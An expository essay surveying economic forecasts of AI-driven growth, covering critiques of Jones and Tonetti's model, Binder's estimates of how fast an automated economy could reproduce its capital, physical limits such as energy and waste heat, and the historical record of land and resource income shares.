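*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to the January version, in which Jones and Tonetti found output only 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey mainly objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real firms have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to behave this way when land is scarce. Coey adds that the model has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and that it takes its parameters from decades in which AI hardly mattered. The faster path in the March version partly addresses this last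 objection, though it too relies on past data, from 1987 to 2017.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input alongside people and machines. This may change less than it seems, since machines in the model already replace people perfectly in any task they can do cheaply enough. Digital workers would speed up growth only by doing tasks that other machines do badly, and many of the slowest tasks are physical. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to model, and does not estimate how much they would add.

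The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, compared with Jones's 13 percent. The blogger accepts most of the model but disputes the dates. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because general-purpose robots will learn many jobs instead of needing a separate invention for each. The historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely show such a change. The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots, and the next several years should largely settle it.

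The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output, and expects later limits to be more like energy. But σ would matter again if energy or land became the limit. At 30 percent a year, output grows 3.6-fold in about five years and 20-fold in a little over eleven. If one of those multiples is the ceiling, as in the last row of the table, growth at this rate reaches it within little more than a decade unless technology raises the ceiling first.

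The September 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which Jones also co-wrote, cover only the years to 2030. GDP that year is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, depending on the scenario. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario is about twice the rate on Jones's fast path in 2030, largely because Jones and Tonetti derive the pace of automation from historical trends, while Korinek and colleagues take the spread of AI as given and work out the consequences, with σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3.

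The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways research speeds up automation, so Korinek and colleagues regard their small estimate of what faster research adds as a likely lower bound. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower by 2030 than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are 34 percent higher because those occupations are the weak links in production.

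Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that AI does 4 percent of tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, and that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. But better data on AI progress may not lead experts to agree, because *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

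### Replacing materials and energy with ideas

Once machines do the work, the ideas prediction holds only if inventions loosen physical limits. A more efficient motor gets more work out of each kilowatt-hour, which raises the ceiling on output just as more productive land does. A substitute material raises σ, which can lift the ceiling much more. In the table, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the last ceiling from 3.6 to 20 times today's output.

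Recycling also raises σ, since it lets machines and energy replace new ore. If each round of recycling recovers 90 percent of a metal, one mined tonne eventually provides as much metal as ten tonnes used only once. At 95 percent, it provides as much as twenty. Energy can't be recycled this way, because a machine turns most of the electricity it uses into heat too diffuse to run another machine.

Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below 1 over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones. They take this as a sign that resources' share of income has stayed low only because people kept developing resource-saving technology.

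Research uses chips, laboratories and electricity, so a shortage of energy or materials also slows the search for ways around it. If machines become so plentiful that only resources limit output, then output in Trammell and Korinek's model is roughly Z·W, where W is the fixed amount of resources and Z is the technology for using them. The inputs to research come out of that output, so the growth rate of Z is proportional to Z^(λ−β), as it was when machines did the research but people still did the production.

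With λ at 1 and β at 3, each doubling of Z cuts growth to a quarter. An economy growing by 20 percent a year slows to 5 percent after one doubling and to 1.25 percent after a second. If resource-saving technology improved as readily as chips have, growth would speed up with each doubling. The ideas prediction depends heavily on which case is closer to the truth. Estimates for chips and software cannot settle this, because developing a better battery or a higher-yielding crop may take years of physical testing. If the number of useful technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without limit and growth must stop, though this could be very far off.

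### Why non-rival does not mean free

An invention that would end a shortage helps only the people who are allowed to use it. If a patented process saves a factory $100 worth of copper on every machine it makes, the patent holder can charge almost $100 per machine for a licence. Each machine needs less copper, so the shortage eases, but the factory's costs hardly fall because the money that used to go to the owners of copper mines now goes to the patent holder.

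While a patent lasts, its owner is in much the same position as the owner of the only road into a valley. Unlike land ownership, a patent expires, usually after 20 years. A trade secret can last longer, but it loses its value if someone leaks it or makes the same discovery independently.

Firms may not develop new ideas without some ability to exclude others from using them. Trammell and Korinek review models in which firms pay for research because they expect to profit until a competitor invents something better. Faster research shortens that period, and if it became short enough, inventions would earn too little to cover their cost and firms would invest less in research. In one of these models, an invention takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. Success in the other stage then earns profits for a shorter time, so firms invest less in it and growth falls. A government could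 avoid this problem by paying for research directly, since it does not need to earn the money back from customers.

AI models are among the ideas that an owner can stop others from using. A company can keep a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, on its own servers and sell only the model's answers. Customers can then use the model only at the company's price and on its terms. A state that controls the company could deny a rival state all access to the model, much as it could deny passage through its territory.

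Barriers to copying AI models are imperfect, partly because a competitor can train its own model on the answers it buys. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the US accused Chinese AI firms of copying models on an industrial scale. A company can keep running a model that others have copied, whereas a country can no longer use territory it has lost. But the company loses its ability to keep others out, along with the income and the lead over competitors that came from it. Two powers can therefore come into conflict over an idea that both could use at the same time.

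## Calculations of physical limits on an automated economy

Economists who build growth models usually treat land or energy as a single quantity, W, without measuring how much exists. Other researchers start from physical data, such as how much steel a factory needs, how long the factory takes to build and how much sunlight reaches the ground. They use these data to estimate how fast machines could multiply and how many times output could double before the Earth ran short of room or energy.

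### How fast machines can reproduce themselves

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, made a detailed estimate of this kind in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used them in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

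Binder takes the 2017 tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors, and adds data on the equipment and buildings each sector uses and how quickly they wear out. Let x list the yearly output of every sector. A is the materials used up per dollar of output, D is the cost of replacing worn-out capital, and B is the stock of capital needed. If people consume nothing, everything left after materials and replacements goes into new capacity, so

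x − A·x − D·x = g·B·x,

where g is the growth rate. With only one sector, this becomes g = (1 − a − d)/b. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and requires 50 cents' worth of machines. The remaining 40 cents buys enough machines to produce another 80 cents a year, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.8.

In an economy with hundreds of sectors, one mix of industries grows fastest, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. That mix is weighted far more toward heavy industry than the US economy is now. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent.

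Binder then replaces all human labour with machines that the economy has to build. A $30,000 robot body, working almost around the clock, does the physical work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. The estimate of 130 assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, the middle of a range that spans four orders of magnitude.

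The table shows Binder's growth rates as he adds each assumption to the ones before it. "Day and night" means wartime-style operation with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Today's operating hours | Day and night | No stops at all | Doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace labour | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
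| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to become useful | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

Binder's central figure for the economy's growth rate is 0.79 a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, the economy reaches 2.2 times its original size after a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half. Binder holds technology fixed, so this growth needs no new ideas beyond those that automate the work.

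The US result is typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them with coarser data. After excluding Ireland and the UK because of data problems, the average was 0.54, the same as the US figure in those data. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39.

### Ores, fuel, delays and consumption

These calculations leave out land because the tables cover things that industries produce and Binder's capital stock consists of equipment and structures. The results therefore apply to an economy where builders can always find another site at no cost.

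Binder accounts for poorer ores. Miners dug ore containing about 2 percent copper in 1900 and about 0.5 percent today, and halving the metal content means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so building a second economy of the present size would roughly double the total ever extracted. Binder estimates that the worst ore in use would then contain 0.37 percent copper and need 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne as today. For an economy ten times the present size, it would need 3.3 times as much. At around 0.1 percent, copper stops forming separate mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract it may rise a hundredfold or more.

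Costlier metals barely affect the growth rate, because mining them is such a small part of the economy. Binder estimates the total reduction at about 0.02 a year. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring, and iron, which the growing economy would need most, is plentiful.

Oil is a more serious problem. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the recoverable supply. If oil and gas production needed five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

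An economy that ran entirely on electricity would avoid this shortage but grow more slowly, at 0.50 a year with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours is not enough, so the solar figure is probably too high.

The table above accounts for this switch only by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel, which lowers growth to 0.70. Binder's estimates for full electrification lower it much more. If we instead start from the solar figure and apply the same delays and consumption, growth is about 0.2 a year, and the economy doubles about every three and a half years. That is far below the headline figure, but still far faster than any large economy has grown.

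Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. At a growth rate of 0.8, machinery and concrete tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could have more than quadrupled if used immediately. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Raising the delay for buildings alone to two years lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

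Consumption makes the largest difference of all. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a patient planner would save,

g = (r − ρ)/η,

where r is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future each year, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5 reproduce the last row of the table. Economists' estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, and changing it within that range moves the result more than all the metal shortages combined. A simpler calculation in Binder's later article has the economy reinvest half its output and double every 20 months.

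### Getting there from today's economy

The US could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast the transition could happen if everyone's consumption stayed at today's level. He measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and the energy sector is the slowest essential sector to expand.

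With factories running day and night, energy output doubles in 2.4 years and doubles again 1.4 years later. Realistic construction delays lengthen the first doubling to about four years. If the economy also saves no more than 30 percent of its output and new capital takes a year to become useful, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Taking apart existing buildings for their materials saves a few months at most, because most of them are in use and houses contain little that a steel mill can use.

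The size of the initial investment has little effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a simplified version of the calculation, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of GDP into self-reproducing industry, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent. Starting with 130 times less money delays the doubling by about seven years, because the new industry makes up the difference by doubling about seven times.

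Some readers objected that advanced chips would limit growth across the economy. Chip plants take years to build and rely on highly specialised machines, so doubling their output every year might be impossible, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by producing more in that sector. Data centres account for 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix.

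A product can still be a bottleneck if it accounts for very little of an economy's output, and the tables average together products that differ greatly in how hard they are to make. djbinder acknowledges that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck, and that growth could slow sharply if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing as assumed. Manufacturers might instead make more chips of older designs, which use more electricity for the same work. The objection therefore remains open, and it applies more to the first decade than to the eventual size of the economy.

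Binder's rates could also be too low, because today's production methods suit a world in which workers are expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes offices and other things that only human workers need, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back some older methods. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. These changes raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year, for a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder is confident about removing offices but much less confident about the other changes.

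### Other estimates of robot doubling times

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure a year earlier by two simpler methods in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. US manufacturers produce just under half the value of their own physical capital each year, so the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Running factories day and night and having AI manage them might shorten this to one year.

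The other method starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot. If it does $240,000 worth of work a year, it pays for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of existing factories. Building new ones quickly costs much more, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering shortens it to about one year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder and a colleague suggested the manufacturing method to Davidson and Hadshar. Davidson and Hadshar also end their appendix more cautiously than they begin it, with an initial doubling time of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

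Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as experience makes robots cheaper. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, the first three take three years in total, the next three take 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. The total never reaches six years, however many doublings there are.

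Forethought also estimates an upper limit on the number of robots. If robots were as energy-efficient as human bodies, which run on about 100 watts, then 5 percent of the sunlight hitting the Earth could power 10^14 of them, or about 12,000 for every person alive. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, so reaching 10^14 would take about 30 doublings. Forethought warns that mines, factories and power plants might not improve as fast as robots do, in which case they would limit the speed of growth.

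### Energy payback time

Power plants are the most likely to set the limit on growth. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy run on such panels cannot grow by more than 10 percent a day, even if everything else is free. Binder calculates that a present-day solar plant takes about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as was used to build it, including what its suppliers used. This caps growth at 0.64 a year, while the equivalent cap for steel is about 19.

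Binder asks how short the payback time could become. Today's panels are heavy mainly because they must survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its replacements. Binder therefore designs a plastic film, about a tenth of a millimetre thick, that lasts one year and absorbs light with two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy needed to build it in about ten days.

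The factories that make the film also take energy and time to build. Including them raises the shortest doubling time for this system to 16 days. Binder's estimates range from about ten days to a month, depending on the design and transport delays. They are upper limits on speed, and they rely on perovskite cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also thinks that power could be easier to speed up than robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

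Some minerals would run short as output grew. The cell design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts, five or six times current world energy use. Tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts. Covering all the world's land with these cells would provide 6,000 terawatts but require more than twice the copper in all identified deposits. Growth could continue past the caesium and iodine shortages because other cell designs need no caesium and seawater contains far more iodine than known reserves.

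### How many doublings the Earth allows

Estimating when growth would reach a physical limit requires both a growth rate and an estimate of how much room is left. Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the founders of Mechanize, estimated the room left in a 2023 review of arguments against explosive growth, which they define as growth of 30 percent a year. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could grow 67-fold. That would take 16 years if output grew 30 percent a year and buildings took up as much land per unit of output as they do now.

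They also tried to estimate how likely it is that some bottleneck will appear, whatever it may be. Since the beginnings of agriculture, economic growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared. Applying a rule for estimating the chance of rare events, they calculate the probability of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold as

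1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40 percent.

This figure rests on a single past case, so it shows little more than that surprises happen. Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a substantially lower probability that land, energy or slow investment would prevent explosive growth. They calculate that growth can explode if inputs that investors can expand have a combined exponent of at least 0.68. That leaves up to 0.32 for land and other fixed inputs, close to the one-third limit that follows from Trammell and Korinek's equations.

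Trammell and Korinek estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface is over 5,000 times present energy use. Since 2^12.3 is about 5,000, energy use can double about 12.3 times before it equals all of that sunlight. If energy use grows as fast as output, this takes about 12 years with output doubling every year, 32 years at 30 percent annual growth and 290 years at 3 percent. The table shows the same calculation for some other limits.

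| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 30% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat comparable to doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 6.6 | 7 | 18 | 160 |
| 5% of sunlight at the surface | 250 | 8.0 | 8 | 21 | 190 |
| All sunlight at the surface | 5,000 | 12.3 | 12 | 32 | 290 |
| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13 | 44 | 44 | 117 | 1,000 |

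The same physical fact can therefore support the claim that limits are far away or that they are close, depending on the expected growth rate. At 3 percent growth the limit is centuries away, but if output doubles every year, the economy would reach it before a child born at the start of the boom finishes school. Mistakes about the size of the limit matter much less than mistakes about the growth rate. A tenfold error in the limit changes the date by about three years if output doubles every year, nine years at 30 percent growth and 78 years at 3 percent.

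The two predictions also look more compatible when we measure the distance to the limit in output instead of years. A 5,000-fold increase would be far larger than the expansion the Industrial Revolution has produced so far, even if it took only a few decades. But sunlight would start to have a price well before anyone had used all of it, because builders would take the sunniest and most convenient land first, and forests and farms need sunlight too.

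### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, applies a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy. The Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 18. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so

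new temperature = 288 K × [(121,500 + waste heat)/121,500]^(1/4),

where 288 K, or 15°C, is the present average. If energy use keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, as it has in the past, waste heat exceeds the absorbed sunlight within 400 years, and the average temperature reaches about 83°C. The oceans boil after about 414 years.

Naudé then argues that artificial superintelligence could speed up growth so much that this point arrives about 26 years after its invention, though the paper's introduction says about 30 and only its abstract says 26. Boiling the oceans takes about 12,000 times present energy use, or 13.6 doublings, so energy use would have to double roughly every two years. This is close to Binder's rate after consumption. Naudé's dates follow from assuming growth that fast, so they are not independent evidence for it.

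The boiling point of water is also an odd choice of limit, since heat would do serious damage much earlier. A hundredfold increase in energy use would release about 3.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly as much extra heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. Naudé's formula gives a warming of about 1°C for this, but it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Climate scientists, who include these feedbacks, expect around 3°C from a doubling of carbon dioxide. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach the hundredfold increase in under seven years.

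The calculation applies better to some energy sources than to others. Nuclear plants, fusion plants and fossil fuels add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. Naudé treats all energy use as extra heat, which overstates the problem for a solar economy. But a solar economy cannot use more sunlight than arrives. Depending on the energy source, either heat or the supply of sunlight stops growth on Earth after about 7 to 13 more doublings.

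### Resources in space

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts. Collecting all of it would allow roughly 32 more doublings after the economy had used all the sunlight at the surface. At one doubling a year, that would postpone the limit from 12 years to 44, and at 3 percent growth from 290 years to about 1,000.

Only industry that moves off the planet could use most of the energy available in space, because power sent down from satellites becomes heat on Earth, just as nuclear power does. Expanding into space would therefore do little for the supply of homes or farmland, though it could free land that mines, factories and data centres would otherwise occupy.

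Beyond the solar system, distance prevents exponential growth in available resources. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the speed of light limits how quickly anyone can gain access to space, however much they invest. If settlers spread at nearly that speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of the time since they left. Doubling it takes another 26 years after the first century, and another 260 after the first thousand years. After three centuries, available resources grow by less than 1 percent a year, and from then on output could grow faster than that only through better use of those resources.

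### Whether anyone would choose to grow this fast

All these calculations concern what machines could do if their owners wanted maximum growth. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the fastest path requires the economy to save over 60 percent of its output by the second year and almost 90 percent by the fourth, while nobody's living standards rise. Binder says no real economy would keep consumption flat for so long, and that he has no good reason to trust any particular model of how much people would save.

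Binder nevertheless expects competition to keep growth high, since a country that refused to automate would fall behind one that did. Even if the US and China agreed to stop, Binder argues, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots, and the potential profits would keep tempting someone to start. But a country can stay competitive without growing as fast as physics allows, as long as its rivals are also holding back. How much of their output countries would reinvest depends on what they fear from one another, which input-output tables don't measure.

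Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They point out that Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and the government gave up in the 1840s. The comparison fits the spread of AI software better than it fits the growth of heavy industry. Blueprints are easy to smuggle, but an economy that doubles every year needs mines, power lines and enormous solar farms, which neighbours can see and governments can refuse to permit.

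## The historical record of land and resource income

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the British economist David Ricardo predicted that landowners would eventually receive most of a growing economy's income. His argument resembles the resource prediction, with a growing human population in place of robots. He defined rent as payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", which excludes payment for barns or drainage.

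### Ricardo's example

In the chapter *On Profits*, Ricardo supposes that ten men on the best land grow 180 quarters of wheat a year (a quarter is an old measure of volume). While such land is freely available, nobody pays rent for it. Once it is all in use, the next ten men must farm worse land, where they grow only 170 quarters. The price of wheat must rise enough to cover their costs. Farmers on the best land get the same price and would be ten quarters better off, so they bid against one another for that land until the landlord receives the ten quarters as rent.

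The farmer's remaining 170 quarters sell for £720, the same as 180 sold for before. But food now costs more, so wages rise and profits fall. The table shows who gets the 180 quarters grown on the best land as farming spreads to worse land.

| Harvest on the worst land in use | Price per quarter | Landlord | Farmer's profit | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | £4.00 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 160 | £4.50 | 20 | 103 | 57 |
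| 140 | £5.14 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| 36 | £20.00 | 144 | 0 | 36 |

In the last row the landlord takes 80 percent of the harvest. Ricardo's numbers are hypothetical, and he expected growth to stop long before that point because nobody invests without a profit. He also acknowledged that better machinery and farming methods repeatedly check the fall in profits.

### Why land's share fell

Fagnart, Germain and Magnus (2015) report in *Strong Sustainability, Rent and Value-Added Sharing* that rent's share of national income fell as Western countries industrialised and is now fairly low. They attribute this partly to resource-saving inventions and partly to discoveries of new deposits. Crawford notes in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* that cereal yields have also doubled since 1972, which let farmers feed a growing population with less than 10 percent more land.

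Landowners kept much of their share of farm income. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) reports that land accounts for 20 to 30 percent of farming costs today, and that its share of income in agricultural societies was also above 20 percent. The main change is that farming became a small part of the economy. If land earns a quarter of farm income, and farming shrinks from 90 percent of the economy to 4 percent, farmland's share of total income falls from about 22 percent to 1 percent. As people grew richer, they spent most of the extra money on things that need little farmland. An automated economy might not repeat this pattern, since its growth could require a lot of electricity and space.

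### The natural resource share since 1970

Eden and Kuruc also measure the share for the whole world. They use the World Bank's estimates of income from oil, gas, coal, minerals and timber. For farmland, they multiply the value of crops and grazing livestock by land's share of farming costs. The total has stayed below 5 percent of world income since 1970, with no clear trend, and has recently been about 3 percent. Meanwhile, the world's population doubled, and both labour and capital grew faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber, wild fish or fossil fuels.

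From this they infer that σ is about 1. In the notation of the fixed-land models, with resources W, all other inputs X and resource share s,

change in ln[s/(1 − s)] = ρ × change in ln(W/X), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

W/X fell but s did not change, so ρ must be zero, which makes σ equal to 1.

The data cannot determine σ this precisely. If the resource share started at 3 percent and the other inputs tripled relative to resources, the share would end at 8.5 percent with σ = 0.5, at 3.9 percent with σ = 0.8 and at 1.8 percent with σ = 2. A rise to 8.5 percent would be hard to miss, but oil shocks could easily hide a rise to 3.9 percent.

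The calculation also assumes that technology improves all inputs equally. If inventors tripled what each unit of resources could do, the share in this example would stay at 3 percent whatever the value of σ. Eden and Kuruc cite research by Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson that explains the flat share this way and treats resources as hard to replace in the short run.

In Eden and Kuruc's data, the resource share fell in the US, China and India as each country grew richer. They interpret this as a sign that resources are hard to replace, but their own formula implies the opposite, because the share can fall as other inputs become more plentiful only if σ is above 1. The decline may also have little to do with σ, since richer people spend a smaller part of their income on food.

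### Three centuries of mineral prices

A resource can become scarcer without its owners' share of income rising much, so prices are a separate test of scarcity. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling argued that the price of an exhaustible resource should rise at the rate of interest. If owners expected it to rise more slowly, they would earn more by selling the resource now and investing the money. At 3 percent interest, the price would rise about 19-fold in a century.

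*Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer 2015, revised 2019) uses data on 65 minerals and fuels from 1700 to 2018. Annual extraction rose more than 6,000-fold over that period, from 3.3 million tonnes to 21 billion, while most inflation-adjusted prices showed no trend. Oil and gas have cost more since the 1970s, probably because oil-producing countries began to limit supply.

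World output grew only about 190-fold over the same period, so the economy now uses over 30 times as much mined material per unit of output as it did in 1700. The data leave out wood, so part of this increase comes from coal and oil replacing it. Even so, inventors kept minerals cheap mainly by making many more deposits worth mining, rather than by helping people use less of them.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer explain the flat prices through geology. Rich ore is rare, and poorer ore contains more metal in total. Each step down to poorer ore takes more research than the last but also makes more metal available. In their model the two effects cancel out, so the cost per tonne stays constant. They acknowledge that geologists disagree about whether the pattern continues at very low concentrations.

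Copper fits this explanation well. Crawford reports that producing a tonne of copper takes 16 times as much rock as in 1900, but that miners have become about 16 times more efficient, so the price has stayed mostly flat. Binder's ore grades imply only about four times as much ore, so Crawford's figure may include the waste rock that miners remove to reach the ore. In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted that the world's copper would last barely 20 years. Such forecasts often start from proven reserves, the deposits that are profitable to mine with current technology. Firms add to these reserves when prices rise or methods improve.

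Mining technologies don't accumulate as other inventions do. In Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model, each new technology works only for ore of a particular grade and loses its value when that grade runs out. Prices therefore rise unless miners keep developing new methods.

How long this can continue depends on how fast mining grows. The Earth's crust contains enough copper for about 76 million years of mining at the current rate. If mining doubled every year, that copper would last about 26 years, even if miners could extract all of it.

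The price record also looks less favourable in other datasets. Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, follows 42 commodities and finds that real prices rose 41 percent between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28 percent a year. Since 1950 they have risen 0.53 percent a year. Both rates are far below Hotelling's prediction. Jacks weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, while Schwerhoff and Stuermer's price index gives a minor mineral the same weight as oil. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement.

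Whether resource prices appear to rise or fall also depends on the dates chosen. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the real prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and all five did. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) finds that by 2024 copper and chromium cost more than in 1980, although Jacks's full index was lower. Simon would have won a similar bet made in 1900 and ending at any time in the next 99 years, but the result became much less clear after China's industrialisation pushed prices up.

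### Housing and city land

Eden and Kuruc leave out urban land. They argue that people could build more cities, so high land prices in existing ones do not show that natural resources are running short. This makes sense for measuring limits on production, but it omits a large part of what landowners earn, including income from places like central London, where the supply of land does not grow when people build new towns elsewhere.

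In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George argued that economic progress raises land rents. A shop or workshop earns more in a growing city because it has more customers and suppliers nearby. Businesses bid for the best sites until most of the extra earnings go to landowners. Ricardo expected better farming methods to hold rents down, at least for a while, but George thought inventions would usually raise rents by increasing what people could produce on a good site.

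Modern evidence partly supports George. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie 2015) measures capital's share of private income in the G7, seven large rich economies, from 1948 to 2010, after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Income from housing rose from about 3 percent of the total to nearly 10 percent. The share from all other capital fell until the 1970s and then partly recovered, so housing accounts for the whole long-run rise in capital's share.

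Rognlie attributes much of the increase in housing income to scarcer land and more expensive construction. People do not cut back much on housing when prices rise, so higher rents more than made up for the smaller amount of housing. Land and housing therefore fit the resource prediction for σ below 1.

These figures overstate what landlords receive. Much of the income is *imputed rent*, the rent statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. Part of it pays for the building or the owner's work on it, and home ownership is widespread. But Rognlie points out that home ownership has not risen nearly enough to explain a threefold increase. The figures also do not show how much of the scarcity comes from limits on building, which governments could relax.

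George's stronger claim, that landowners would take most of the gains from progress, does not fit the record. Even now, about 90 percent of private income in these countries comes from sources other than housing. City rents may also be a poor guide to where land would become valuable in an automated economy, because people pay to live near other people, while a solar farm or robot factory could go wherever there is sunlight and a power line.

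### The commodity boom of the 2000s

Resource incomes have risen quickly when demand has. In an analysis for VoxEU, an economics website, Jacks and Stuermer found that rapid industrialisation and urbanisation had driven commodity booms since 1870. The boom caused by China's growth is the best recent example of how a sudden increase in industrial output can raise resource owners' income.

*The Natural Resource Boom and the Uneven Fall of the Labor Share* (Dávila, Fernández and Zuleta, 2021) covers 47 countries between 1995 and 2010. Natural resources' share of income grew by about 12 percent from its initial level, more than the share of any other input. To separate the effect of resource prices from other changes, Dávila, Fernández and Zuleta compared countries whose exports were more and less exposed to Chinese demand. They estimate that the resource boom explains about a quarter of the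 worldwide fall in labour's share during the 2000s.

In the model, a country that earns more from resources spends more on local services. Workers and investment move into those services from other export industries, such as manufacturing, which rely more on skills and machines. As a result, the shares of income going to skills and machines fall, while the share going to basic labour hardly changes.

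This makes the estimate harder to interpret, because the actual fall in labour's share came entirely from basic labour. The boom can explain part of that fall only if it held back income from skills, which would otherwise have offset more of it. The fall was also small, at about 5 percent of the share's starting level from 1995 to 2010, so a quarter of it is a little over 1 percent of that level.

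### From scarce labour to plentiful machines

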